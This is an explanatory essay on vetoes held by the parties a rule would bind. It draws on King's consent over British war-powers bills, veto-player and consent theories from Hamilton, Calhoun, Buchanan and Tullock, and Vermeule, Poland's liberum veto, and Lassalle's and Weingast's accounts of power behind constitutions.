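# Vetoes held by the parties that a rule would bind

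## What a veto over one's own limits is, and how it works

A veto is a formal power to stop others from making, changing or enforcing a rule. Sometimes its holder is also the bound party, the actor whose power the rule would limit. A president may veto a bill on presidential war powers, a state may block a treaty on weapons that it owns, and a company may rewrite safety rules that it has promised to follow. Some scholars and politicians argue that such vetoes entrench the holder, making its position harder to take away than it was to gain. Others argue that they make rules fairer and more stable, because the bound party has agreed to them. Sceptics of both views reply that a party strong enough to obtain a veto could have resisted the rule without one.

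One example is a British bill of 1999, though it is not obvious whose veto stopped it. On 26 January that year, Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to bring in a bill requiring a majority vote of the House before British forces took military action against Iraq. Britain had joined in air strikes on Iraq the month before. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of debates, Dalyell accepted that some operations, such as a rescue of British nationals, might have to stay secret, but he was targeting long campaigns "with no clear end in sight". The House gave him leave without a recorded vote.

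The bill came up for its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principle, on 16 April, but the Commons did not debate it then or later. The Deputy Speaker, Michael Lord, announced that nobody had signified the Queen's consent and asked Dalyell to name another day. Dalyell named one in July, then asked whether it was right that the Commons should need the Queen's consent to discuss its own role in approving a war. Lord answered that the reason for the missing consent was no business of the Chair, and that he could not put the question to the House without consent (Hansard, 1999).

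### King's consent, step by step

King's consent, called Queen's consent until 2022, is the monarch's permission for Parliament to proceed with a bill that affects the Crown's own powers or property. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, giving consent does not imply approval of the bill's contents. Consent is separate from royal assent, which is the monarch's final approval of a bill that both Houses have passed. Consent comes earlier and applies to fewer bills, and monarchs no longer refuse assent.

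*King's and Prince's Consent* (2022), by the government's bill drafters in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, explains which bills need the monarch's consent. They are bills that affect the monarch's revenues, estates or personal interests, and bills that affect the royal prerogative. The prerogative is what remains of the monarch's old legal authority where no statute has replaced it, and it includes the power to wage war. The bills that banned chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions all needed consent, because they limited the armed forces' existing freedom to choose methods of waging war. A 2017 bill against attacks on cultural property did not need consent, because British forces already had no legal right to make such attacks.

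Officials of the two Houses decide whether a bill needs consent, and in doubtful cases their practice is to require it. This leaves borderline cases open to dispute. In 2019, the MP Yvette Cooper proposed a bill to make the government delay Britain's exit from the European Union. Craig (2019) argued in *Why Royal Consent Is Required for the Proposed Article 50 Extension Bill* that it needed consent.

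Once the officials have decided, a government department sends the Palace the draft bill and a letter asking for consent, allowing at least 14 days. A backbench MP cannot write this letter and has to ask the relevant minister to arrange for it, according to UK Parliament's *The process*, a chapter of a 2014 committee report. By convention the monarch accepts ministers' advice, and a request for consent implies advice to grant it. Ministers who dislike a bill therefore don't need to advise a refusal, because they can choose not to request consent. If consent arrives, a Privy Counsellor (a member of the monarch's formal council of advisers, and almost always a serving minister) signifies it in the chamber, and the bill can proceed.

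Accounts of the 1999 bill differ on whether the Queen refused consent on her ministers' advice or ministers never sent the letter, though the result for Dalyell was the same. The second account is more likely if Ellis (2021), speaking for the government in *Queen's Consent*, correctly told the Commons that no monarch has refused consent in modern times.

The Crown formally held this veto, but its real users were the ministers whom the bill would have bound. Fikfak and Hooper explain in *Parliament's Secret War* that the decision to enter an armed conflict legally belongs to the Prime Minister, who exercises the prerogative in the monarch's name. Dalyell saw this and told the House that his objection was not against the Palace. The monarch has a personal stake in the rule only when a bill touches the monarch's private estates. *On Crown consent* (2013) calls consent to such bills "interest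 consent", which it separates from "prerogative consent" and justifies as a protection for the monarch's impartiality.

The veto also has no firmer basis than parliamentary procedure. The Political and Constitutional Reform Committee's *Impact of Queen's consent on legislative process* (2014) concluded that the two Houses could abolish consent without passing a law, by addresses to the Crown followed by a resolution of each House. Either House may also petition the Crown to give consent to a particular bill. When MPs discussed this in 1911, one recalled a single precedent for it, from 1868, and believed that Queen Victoria had agreed only after her prime minister, Disraeli, advised her to (Hansard, 1911).

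Parliament has since limited ministers' ability to block backbench bills by not seeking consent. The committee wanted ministers to seek consent for these bills routinely, to end any suspicion that they were using it as a veto. The government replied that it would generally do so on request, even for bills it opposed, but not for a bill that plainly had no prospect of making progress. That is a large exception, because few backbench bills make progress without the government's help. A more significant change came in February 2015, when the Commons agreed, in a short debate recorded in Hansard's *Queen’s and Prince of Wales’s Consent* (2015), that consent should be signified at third reading, the last stage in each House. MPs could now debate a bill like Dalyell's at second reading without consent, though they still could not pass it.

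### The bill that got consent in 2005

Six years after Dalyell's attempt, Clare Short, who had resigned from the Cabinet over the Iraq war, brought in a broader bill that covered armed conflict anywhere. It would have required the Prime Minister to present both Houses with a report giving the reasons and legal authority for a deployment, and to get the approval of both. In an emergency he could have sent troops first, but if Parliament then refused approval, he would normally have had 30 days to withdraw them.

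This time the government sought consent, and Hansard's *Armed Forces (Parliamentary Approval for Participation in Armed Conflict) Bill* (2005) notes at the start of its record for 21 October 2005 that consent had been signified. MPs debated the bill for most of that Friday. Geoff Hoon, the Leader of the House, opposed it for the government, arguing that it would slow down urgent deployments and that no statute could define in advance when an armed conflict begins. Short moved the closure, a motion to end the debate and vote, which needs at least 100 votes in favour. An encyclopedia entry on the *Armed Forces (Parliamentary Approval for Participation in Armed Conflict) Bill* gives the result as 91 to 12, so the debate continued. Asked whether he would finish before business had to stop at 2.30, Hoon replied that he still had "very considerable material" to get through. He was still speaking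 at 2.30, and the bill ran out of time. The House postponed the debate until the following March, but the bill never got past second reading.

The government got its way in both 1999 and 2005, but only the 1999 case was a veto. In April 1999 the Deputy Speaker could not put the question, however many members supported the bill. In 2005 nine more supporters in the chamber would have forced a vote. Jeremy Corbyn, a sponsor of Dalyell's 1999 bill, presented another bill of this type in March 2026, and Westminster Brief's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* (2026) lists no activity on it after its introduction.

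### Forms of veto

Vetoes differ in what others can do after the holder objects. An absolute veto is final. The power to withhold King's consent is an absolute veto over the bill in hand, though Parliament could change the procedure that requires consent. A qualified veto can be overridden by a larger majority, as when two-thirds of each house of Congress pass a bill against an American president's objection. A suspensive veto only delays. The House of Lords can hold up most bills from the Commons for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them alone. If the rule concerns a war that ends within that year, the delay may be enough to keep the rule from applying to it.

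Some actors have no formal veto but hold enough votes to block a decision. If a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, a member with 16 per cent holds a blocking share and can stop it alone. The United States is in roughly this position in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85 per cent. Under a consensus rule, any participant can block a decision by objecting, whatever the size of its vote.

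A bound party may also wait until others have made the rule before it acts, for example by keeping the power to amend or interpret it. British practice on war has moved in this direction since 2003, when the government let the Commons vote before the invasion of Iraq. In 2011 ministers accepted a convention that MPs should be able to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. The convention has had some force, as the government held back from military action in Syria in 2013 after losing a vote by 13 votes. But ministers judge what counts as an exception. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* describes how they ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 and on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024 without a prior vote, although they had been considering the second operation for days. A foreign secretary promised in 2011 to put the convention into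 a firmer form, but the government later dropped the idea.

A party can also use control over appointments to prevent a rule from being enforced. The rule stays in force, but nobody is in office to apply it. Members of the World Trade Organization choose the judges of its appeal body by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal, though members had not repealed any of the trade rules.

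### Influence, disobedience and exit

A powerful actor has other ways to escape a rule that are easily confused with a veto. The most common is lobbying. If the other parties refuse to give in, lobbying fails and the rule passes, whereas a veto holder can still stop it.

King's consent shows how a veto and influence can mix. According to the encyclopedia article *Queen's Consent*, the Palace has sometimes asked ministers to change draft laws, including a 1973 companies bill with new transparency measures, which it knew about in advance because of the consent procedure. The 2014 committee had found no evidence that bills were altered as part of that procedure, and Ellis denied in 2021 that the government amends bills to secure consent. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Ministers can agree to the Palace's requests without any threat to withhold consent, and that would be influence.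 The veto gave the Palace a draft of the bill and two weeks' notice, which most lobbyists do not get.

A party can disobey a rule only once it exists. If Short's bill had become law, a prime minister who sent troops into battle without a vote would have broken it and faced whatever response courts, voters and colleagues chose. A veto spares its holder this risk by keeping the bill from becoming law.

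Exit means leaving a regime, or never joining it, to escape its rules. A state that withdraws from a treaty is free of it, but the treaty still binds the remaining states, whereas a veto stops the rule for everybody. A veto holder also gives up less, because it keeps the benefits of membership while blocking the part that would hurt it. Exit and veto are harder to tell apart when a rule would be worthless without one particular member, because that member's threat to leave can stop the rule as surely as a vote against it. Whether a formal veto adds anything in such a case is disputed.

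### The veto-player model

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explained how vetoes affect policy. He defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, which is the rule (or absence of a rule) that stays in force when nothing new is agreed. The simplest version of his model uses only a line and a few numbers.

Let the line measure the holder's freedom of action, from 0 (none) to 100 (no limits). The legislature's ideal point is 30 and the holder's is 80. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal point. The legislature makes proposals, the holder can veto them, and a party that is indifferent accepts the change.

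Suppose the status quo is 60. The legislature wants to move it down towards its ideal of 30, but the holder's ideal is 80, so the holder vetoes any step down. The holder wants to move up, and the legislature refuses. The same reasoning applies at every point from 30 to 80, so no policy in that range can change. Outside the range, the two sides can agree on a change. At 90 the holder has more freedom than it wants (a ruler may welcome some limits, for instance to reassure lenders), and it will accept anything down to 70, which is as far below its ideal as 90 is above. The legislature therefore proposes 70 and gets it.

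Now suppose a supermajority of legislators can override the veto. If the legislators are lined up by their ideal points, from those who want the least freedom for the holder to those who want the most, the decisive legislator is the one whose vote completes the supermajority, counting from the low end. Suppose this legislator's ideal is 50 and the status quo is 60. A policy of 40 is as far from 50 as the status quo is, so 40 is the lowest proposal the decisive legislator will support. Everyone with an ideal below 50 prefers 40 to 60 and votes for it too. The legislature proposes 40, the holder vetoes it, and the override succeeds.

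| Status quo | Result with an absolute veto | Result with an override at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 75 | 75 | 30 |
| 90 | 70 | 30 |

The override shrinks the stuck range from 30–80 to 30–50. Some of the range remains because at 40 the decisive legislator sides with the holder against any further cut. The override leaves a status quo of 50 in place but lets the legislature cut one of 60 to 40. A holder at 60 that foresees this would do better to give up 10 points of freedom before the legislature acts, if it can.

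How far apart the veto players are matters more than how many there are. In the first example, adding a veto player with an ideal of 60 changes nothing, because 60 already lies between 30 and 80. Adding one with an ideal of 95 extends the stuck range to 30–95. A consensus rule among many states can therefore be harmless when they want similar things, but a single outlier is enough to cause deadlock.

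The model leaves out disobedience, exit and trades in which the holder accepts a limit in return for money or another favour. It also takes the status quo as given, although the results depend heavily on it. If there is no rule yet, the veto protects the holder's freedom. If a strict rule is already in force, a legislature that wants to keep it can likewise block the holder from loosening it. The results also depend on who makes the proposals. From a status quo of 10, a legislature that controls the agenda moves the policy to 30. A holder that controlled the agenda would instead propose 50, which the legislature likes exactly as much as 10, and would end up with 20 points more. Control of the agenda can also make a veto unnecessary. Ministers who can let a bill run out of time don't need to refuse consent to it, and in 2005 they gave it.

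## The view that the bound party's consent makes rules fairer and more stable

The maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own case) counts against giving the bound party a veto. Defenders answer that the people who write the rule are seldom neutral either. A legislature that limits a president may want his powers for itself, and a majority that taxes a minority may spend the money on its own members. If neither side is impartial, a rule that both must accept may be fairer than one that either side writes alone. It may also last longer, because the bound party has less reason to overturn it.

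### Hamilton's shield for the president

Alexander Hamilton made this case for the American presidency in March 1788, when New York had yet to ratify the proposed Constitution. The draft gave the president a qualified veto, which two-thirds of each house could override. Hamilton (1788) argued in *The Federalist 73* that legislatures tend to absorb the powers of the other branches, and that written limits would not stop them. A president without a veto could lose his authority gradually through successive resolutions, or all at once in a single vote.

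The same essay also defends the rule that Congress may not raise or cut a president's pay during his term. Without it, Hamilton thought, Congress could cut a president's pay to force him to obey or raise it to bribe him. The pay rule protects only the president's income and gives him no say over legislation. Congress could still reduce his other powers through ordinary laws, so he needed a veto to protect them.

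Hamilton considered self-defence the veto's main purpose and better legislation a secondary one. Critics objected that one man was unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature. Hamilton replied that the man holding the veto did not need to be wiser. Legislatures sometimes act in haste or under the influence of a faction, and someone who examines the same bill from a different position is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Hamilton conceded that a veto can stop good laws as well as bad ones, but he believed that American legislatures changed their laws far too often and that stopping a number of bad laws was worth losing a few good ones.

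He preferred a qualified veto to an absolute one, partly because he expected presidents to use it more. Even a British king, he wrote, would hesitate to reject a bill that both Houses had passed, and would use his influence to stop it before it reached him. A president who merely asked Congress to reconsider would cause less offence, and if he prevailed he would have a large part of Congress on his side. He also expected the prospect of a veto to discourage legislators from proposing some bad bills.

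New York's governor already had a veto of this kind, which he shared with senior judges. Hamilton was glad that the Constitution gave judges no part in the president's veto. He argued that a judge who had given an opinion on a bill might be biased when he later had to interpret it, and that judges who worked closely with the executive might adopt its politics. He therefore took seriously the danger of judges ruling on their own case, though he accepted the same danger in the president's veto.

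Hamilton's argument is strongest when a bill would take away a power that the Constitution gave the president. It is weaker when the president has already exceeded his powers and the bill would enforce the old limit, because he can veto that bill too. The president decides which kind of bill he is facing, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote.

### Calhoun's veto for every major interest

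John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, who was vice-president from 1825 to 1832 and then a senator, wanted vetoes for economic and regional interests as well as for offices. He set out the theory in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, the year after his death, and reprinted in the modern collection *Union and Liberty* (Calhoun 1992). He starts from the premise that whoever holds power tends to abuse it. Elections make rulers answer to the voters, he argues, but where voters' interests conflict, elections only transfer control to the largest coalition, which is as tempted to abuse power as an unelected ruler would be.

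The coalition can do this through laws that look equal. Suppose everyone pays the same tax, and the government spends most of the proceeds in one region. People in that region receive more than they pay, while everyone else receives less than they pay. Voters in the favoured region gain whenever taxes and spending rise together, so they have a reason to vote for more of both.

Calhoun did not think a written constitution could prevent this. The majority does not need constitutional limits to protect itself, so it reads the government's powers broadly. The minority reads them narrowly, but the majority controls the government and can act on its own reading. Separate branches do not help if the same majority controls them all. He proposed a "concurrent majority", in which the government could act only with the consent of every major interest, each deciding by its own internal majority.

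Calhoun argued that giving each interest a veto would not paralyze government, because every interest fears anarchy and that fear would push them all to compromise on measures that benefited each of them. He thought simple majority rule was less stable, because a minority with no peaceful means of resistance must either submit or fight. The great powers made a related argument in 1945 for their vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

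The minority Calhoun had in mind was the slaveholding South. In 1828 he anonymously drafted South Carolina's protest against a high federal tariff, which many southerners saw as a subsidy to northern manufacturers at their expense. In the protest he developed the doctrine of nullification, under which a single state could cancel a federal law within its own borders. He also defended slavery, calling it "a positive good" in a Senate speech of 1837. An essay published by the Online Library of Liberty (2021) treats the concurrent majority and the defence of racial slavery as the two contributions for which he is known.

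Calhoun's theory assumed that all members of an interest want the same things from the government, so they can trust its majority to speak for them. In South Carolina, enslaved people were more than half of the population by 1850 and had no part in choosing that majority. His system would have let the slaveholding states block any federal law against slavery. The people whom the law would have freed had no veto and no vote, so the slaveholders' consent would not have been evidence that the resulting rules were fair.

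Minority vetoes can serve better causes. The peace settlements in Bosnia in 1995 and Northern Ireland in 1998 gave the main communities similar vetoes so that none had to fear permanent rule by the others. But the negotiators had to decide which groups would get vetoes, and people outside those groups received less protection.

### Buchanan and Tullock on how many people must agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the protection that a veto gives against the trouble of getting everyone to agree, which Calhoun had not done. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, which Econlib has republished, considers a person who must choose a group's voting rule before she knows which future decisions will help or hurt her.

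She expects two burdens. The first is harm from decisions that others make without her consent. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the city's expense, for example, residents would order too many and everyone would have to pay for them. This harm falls as the number of required votes rises, and it is zero under unanimity because she can block anything that would hurt her. The second burden is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of required votes, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

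An example with ten voters and invented numbers shows how the best voting rule depends on how much harm decisions can do. Let *k* be the number of voters who must agree, and suppose that the expected harm to each voter is 10(10 − *k*) and the burden of bargaining is *k*². The total is 100 − 10*k* + *k*². Its slope, −10 + 2*k*, is zero when *k* is 5, so the best rule requires five votes. If decisions can do twice as much harm, the total becomes 200 − 20*k* + *k*², which is lowest when *k* is 10, so the best rule is unanimity.

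| Votes required | Bargaining cost | Total cost | Total cost if harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91 | 181 |
| 3 | 9 | 79 | 149 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| 6 | 36 | 76 | 116 |
| 8 | 64 | 84 | 104 |
| 9 | 81 | 91 | 101 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A bare majority of six has no special status in the table. Buchanan and Tullock concluded the same about majority rule in general, and recommended stricter voting rules for decisions that could do severe damage, such as redefining or confiscating property. This is a reasonable argument for giving a bound party a strong say when a rule could ruin it.

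The group can also leave a matter without a rule. Suppose each voter loses 80 if it does. With the original level of harm, the voters would then gain by deciding collectively under any requirement from three votes to seven. Unanimity would leave them worse off than having no rule, because its total is 100.

Unanimity would always be best if bargaining took no time or effort, as Buchanan and Tullock explain in another chapter on Econlib, *The Rule of Unanimity*. Their example is a factory whose smoke dirties nearby homes. If the residents value clean air at more than a filter would cost, they can pay for the filter, and everyone, including the factory's owners, will vote for the arrangement. If no payment would satisfy both sides, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the smoke does too little damage to justify the filter. On this account, the bound party's consent is a test of whether a rule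 does more good than harm.

The theory gives less support to a veto for one named party. All ten voters have the same power to object, and none of them knows in advance who will need it. A president, however, knows that a war powers rule would bind him. Buchanan and Tullock argued that people who had to agree unanimously on a constitution would reject provisions designed to benefit identifiable individuals or small groups. Calhoun's South also fits their warning that the analysis has little relevance where class, race or religion divides a society into lasting camps and one camp starts with a clear advantage.

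### Vermeule's case against the maxim

Buchanan and Tullock hardly discuss impartial judges, though nobody would need a veto for self-protection if a neutral body could set the limits. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule doubts that such a body is always available or always desirable, and he calls the nemo iudex maxim a misleading half-truth.

Vermeule first argues that someone must make the final decision. If federal courts do not decide the limits of their own jurisdiction, state courts will decide the limits of theirs. An independent body may only move the problem, because interested politicians design it and can interfere with it later. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the independent commission that drew the state's electoral districts. But the state's supreme court soon reinstated her, so such bodies are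 not always as weak as Vermeule's example suggests.

Even where an impartial body is available, it may lack expertise, because the people who know the most about a matter often have a stake in it. American judges rule on requests that they withdraw from a case for bias, partly because a second judge would have to learn the case from the beginning. Legislators in many states draw their own districts, and defenders of the practice say that legislators know the local communities best. Many agencies write rules, investigate breaches and then judge the cases they bring. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to both investigate and judge cases, reasoning that a ban would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

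Independence is another reason to let an institution judge its own affairs. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison thought it indecent for legislators to set their own pay, but he also feared that federal legislators would become dependent on the states if the states paid them. He suggested tying their pay to the price of wheat or another commodity. Most delegates thought this undesirable or unworkable, and the convention let Congress set the amount. Federal judges also hear lawsuits about their own salaries, because every available judge has the same interest. Vermeule is less sure about this practice, and suggests that if no impartial judge can hear a case, perhaps no judge should.

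The last consideration is energy, the eighteenth-century term for officials' willingness and ability to act. At the Philadelphia convention, Edmund Randolph wanted to deny the president the power to pardon treason, since the traitors might be the president's own agents. The convention kept the power, and Hamilton later defended the decision by arguing that a quick offer of pardon could end a rebellion, whereas a legislature might take too long to meet.

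Vermeule recommends looking for other safeguards before taking a decision away from interested parties. A president who pardons his accomplices can still face impeachment, for instance, and each house of Congress can expel its own members only by a two-thirds vote. In a later book chapter, *The Risks of Impartiality* (2013), he argues more generally for optimising impartiality instead of maximising it. He offers no formula for doing so, and admits that designers will often have to guess.

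These safeguards affect how far his examples support a veto. Congress sets its own pay by public law, which the president can veto, and voters can punish members for it. A constitutional amendment now also delays any change until after the next election. When a party has an absolute veto over its own limits, outsiders have far fewer ways to respond. Vermeule also questions Hamilton's reasoning. He notes that the theory of checks and balances assumes that officials defend their institution, but they may care more about their party or their own careers. A president's allies in Congress may welcome the growth of his powers, in which case he would have less need of a veto to defend them.

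### Holding out and the status quo

A party whose consent is essential can charge for it. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock explain how the voting rule affects the price. Suppose a project would bring ten landowners a joint gain of 100. If all ten must agree, each can hold out for most of the gain. If eight are enough, the others can do without an owner who asks for too much. Some American cities had a similar rule, under which the owners of a fifth of the nearby property could block an exception to the zoning laws. Getting 80 per cent of the owners to agree is much easier than getting all of them, because the last few lose their bargaining power.

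In the ten-voter example, when harm doubles, unanimity is only one point better than a nine-vote rule, with a total cost of 100 against 101. If the tenth voter's haggling adds just two points to the bargaining cost, the nine-vote rule becomes better.

Lowering the voting threshold does not remove a veto held by a named party. A rule may need only five votes out of ten, but if one of the five must come from the party it would bind, no other voter can take that party's place.

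Someone who refuses every offer also loses, because he receives no share of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected two rational bargainers to settle in the end. Calhoun relied on the same pressure when he predicted that fear of anarchy would produce compromise. The pressure is much weaker when the veto holder is content with the status quo. A factory owner who may pollute for free, for example, loses only what the residents might have paid him to stop.

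The status quo also determines who has to pay. If the law banned smoke until everyone agreed to allow it, the factory would have to pay the residents. Unanimity is therefore neutral between the two sides only if the starting position is fair, and nobody had to consent to that position. Hamilton saw a bias towards existing law as an advantage, which is reasonable if existing law is tolerable and legislatures change it too often. But the bias worked against enslaved people in Calhoun's South Carolina, because existing law kept them enslaved.

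### Poland's liberum veto

Few legislatures have taken the requirement of consent as far as the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. It normally met for six weeks every two years. Local assemblies of nobles elected its deputies, who were also nobles, and often bound them with instructions. Laws required unanimous agreement, and under the *liberum veto* (Latin for "free veto"), any deputy could object to a proposal. The Sejm treated all the laws of a session as a single package, so a deputy who refused to withdraw an objection could end the session and cancel everything it had agreed.

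In 1652, Władysław Siciński refused to let the Sejm sit beyond its six weeks, and historians usually count this as the first time a single deputy ended a session. In 1688, a session collapsed before the deputies had elected a speaker. Of the roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. The failures became more common, and during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only the session of 1736 passed any legislation.

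The nobles valued the veto as a guarantee against royal power. A king who wanted a larger army needed them to agree to new taxes, and many feared he would use the army against them. The veto did protect them, as Hamilton wanted the presidential veto to protect the president. Poland's kings never became absolute rulers, and the nobles kept their privileges.

Russia and Prussia also wanted the Polish army to stay small. In 1717, with Russian troops in the country, the Sejm set the army's size at 24,000 men. Prussia, with a much smaller population, had about 80,000 by 1740. Any increase required unanimity, so a foreign envoy could block one by paying only a few deputies, whereas under majority rule he would have needed the support of half the chamber. Prussian agents bribed deputies at the 1744 session, which broke up without enlarging the army. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve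 the liberum veto, and in 1768 Russia forced the Sejm to accept it as a permanent part of the constitution.

In the *Disquisition*, Calhoun cited Poland in support of his theory because its government had lasted for some two centuries with a veto for every member, including the years of its greatest power. He conceded that Poland had carried the principle to an extreme, and blamed its fall on neighbours who manipulated the election of its kings. But for much of the period he praised, deputies who objected usually gave way, out of respect for the majority or in return for concessions. Compromise became rarer after 1652, although the requirement of unanimity had not changed. Calhoun's theory depends on every veto holder losing from deadlock, but a deputy paid by Prussia gained from it.

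The veto was only one cause of Poland's weakness. Poland's neighbours were powerful, and many nobles would have resisted paying for a larger army under any voting rule. Nobles could also lawfully avoid the unanimity rule by forming a confederation, a sworn league whose Sejm decided by majority. The Sejm that met in 1788 was confederated and soon voted for an army of 100,000, though the country could not raise that many. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded a year later in support of Polish nobles who opposed the constitution, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

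## The view that a veto only reflects power the holder already has

Sceptics about vetoes argue that a party that controls the army, the money or a technology others depend on can defeat a rule even without a formal right to block it. On this view, such a party often holds a veto too, but only because nobody could refuse it one, so taking the veto away would change little. The sceptics draw this lesson from cases like Poland's, where abolishing the liberum veto did not save the country.

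### Lassalle on real and written constitutions

Ferdinand Lassalle, a German socialist who founded an early workers' party in 1863, gave the best-known statement of this view in a speech to a liberal association in Berlin on 16 April 1862. An abridged English translation appeared in 1942 as *On the Essence of Constitutions*. Lassalle asked his audience to imagine that fires had destroyed every copy of every Prussian law, so the country had to write new ones. If the people decided to give the king no position, he would reply that the army still obeyed him and would bring out the cannon on his orders, so he would keep whatever position he wanted. Lassalle concluded that a king whom the army obeys is part of the constitution.

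The same was true of people without soldiers. If the government restored the medieval guilds, whose rules made factory production impossible, the big manufacturers would close their works, and the unemployed would fill the streets demanding jobs and bread. If it turned the national bank against the large bankers, it would lose the only lenders who could supply a big sum at once. Neither group had or needed a formal veto over these measures. Lassalle also counted public opinion and, in extreme cases, ordinary citizens among those with such power. He thought an attempt to bring back serfdom would fail because people would rather die than submit.

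Lassalle called this balance of forces the real constitution, which the written constitution puts into legal language. Prussia's upper house, for example, allowed a small group of landowners to veto anything the elected lower house passed. On Lassalle's account, the landowners were influential because the king, who had the cannon, listened to them, and not because they held this veto. The electoral law gave the 153,808 richest voters as much weight as the 2,691,950 poorest. The king appointed all military officers, and the army swore no oath to the constitution.

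Lassalle argued that when the two constitutions conflict, the written one always loses. His evidence was the revolution of 1848. In March the people of Berlin forced the king's troops to retreat, and a National Assembly began to draft a constitution. Lassalle thought the Assembly should have changed the army first, for instance by cutting military service to six months and letting soldiers elect their junior officers, but it left the army as it was. In November the government dissolved the Assembly and disarmed the citizens. The king then issued a fairly liberal constitution of his own, and over the following years he and his ministers revised it in his favour. On this view, a reformer who abolishes a veto but leaves the army alone would repeat the Assembly's mistake.

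### The fight over the Prussian army, 1860–1866

Lassalle was speaking during a dispute over the army. In 1860 the regent, the future King William I, proposed to call up about 63,000 recruits a year instead of 40,000 and keep them for three full years. He also wanted to reduce the role of the Landwehr, a militia with many middle-class officers. Most liberals in the lower house would have accepted a larger army, but they objected to the long service and the weaker militia. The house could refuse the money, and although it paid for the changes provisionally in 1860 and 1861, it struck them out of the budget in September 1862.

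William considered abdicating but instead made Otto von Bismarck head of the government. In a speech that Speakola reproduces, Bismarck told deputies that a constitutional crisis was an honour rather than a disgrace. The upper house rejected the lower house's version of the budget, which left Prussia without one. The constitution required the king and both houses to agree on a budget law every year, but it had no provision for a failure to agree. Bismarck claimed that the king had to fill this gap because the state could not stop working. The constitution also allowed the government to keep collecting existing taxes, so it still had an income.

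Bismarck governed without a lawful budget for four years. His government went ahead with the army reform and won wars against Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. Conservatives made large gains in an election held on the day of the decisive battle against Austria. That September the lower house approved the past spending by 230 votes to 75.

Lassalle claimed as early as November 1862 that Bismarck had confirmed his theory. In *Die normative Kraft der Verfassung* ("The Normative Force of the Constitution"), the German constitutional lawyer Konrad Hesse (1959) rejected the theory but conceded that the budget conflict seemed to support it. The lower house had a veto over the budget but could not stop a king who had soldiers and tax revenue. But the weaker side held this veto. The conflict did not test whether the king's own veto over legislation was worth anything to him, because he never lost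 it. Bismarck also asked for parliament's approval after he had won, when nobody could have forced him to, so he evidently thought a legal basis was worth having.

### Does the view explain too much?

Hesse's main objection is that Lassalle's view would leave constitutional law with no force of its own. No written rule ever matches political reality exactly, and if reality prevails at every mismatch, lawyers can only record and justify what the powerful have already done. This objection does not refute Lassalle, since an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. But Hesse also observed that people who repeat the theory usually forget public opinion, which Lassalle had included among the forces. If a written rule changes what the public will tolerate, the rule is itself a source of power.

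The theory can also become circular if a sceptic judges the holder's strength by whether the veto survives. To avoid this, the sceptic has to measure strength separately from the veto. The economist Herschel Grossman (2002) suggests a way to do this in *Constitution or Conflict?*, where he argues that groups can settle a dispute through a constitution only if, among other conditions, no party would have a big advantage in a civil conflict. An observer can estimate that advantage from troops and money before checking who holds a veto.

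Written constitutions often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. People rely on courts, federalism and the separation of powers to protect political promises, but the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asks why these institutions should be any harder to overturn than the promises themselves.

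### Weingast's coordination game

The political scientist Barry Weingast accepts that a rule needs force behind it, and explains how the rule can help to bring that force together. Lassalle had already noticed how difficult this was. He said the nation was stronger than the army but unorganised, and "nobody therefore knows exactly how many will follow him". He had seen this in November 1848, when the National Assembly called on Prussians to stop paying taxes and few did. Lassalle went to prison for his part in the resistance in Düsseldorf.

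*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler will respect limits only if it is in his interest, and that depends on whether citizens would act together against him. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) turns the model into a laboratory game with specific payoffs.

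In their game, a ruler faces two groups, A and B. If he respects their rights and they leave him alone, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. If he takes from both and gets away with it, he has 12 and each group has 2. Resisting costs a group 1, and it works only if both groups do it. The ruler then gets 0 and each group gets 7. Once he has taken from both, the groups face these payoffs:

| | B gives in | B resists |
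|---|---|---|
| **A gives in** | A 2, B 2 | A 2, B 1 |
| **A resists** | A 1, B 2 | A 7, B 7 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do, because giving in gets it 2, resisting alone gets it 1, and resisting together gets it 7. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will resist. By resisting, A can expect 7*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 6*p*. Giving in gets it 2 whatever B does, so A should resist if *p* is above 1/6. The ruler must also estimate the chance of joint resistance. He gets 6 by behaving well and 12 by taking from both groups unopposed, so he does better on average by taking only if that chance is below one half.

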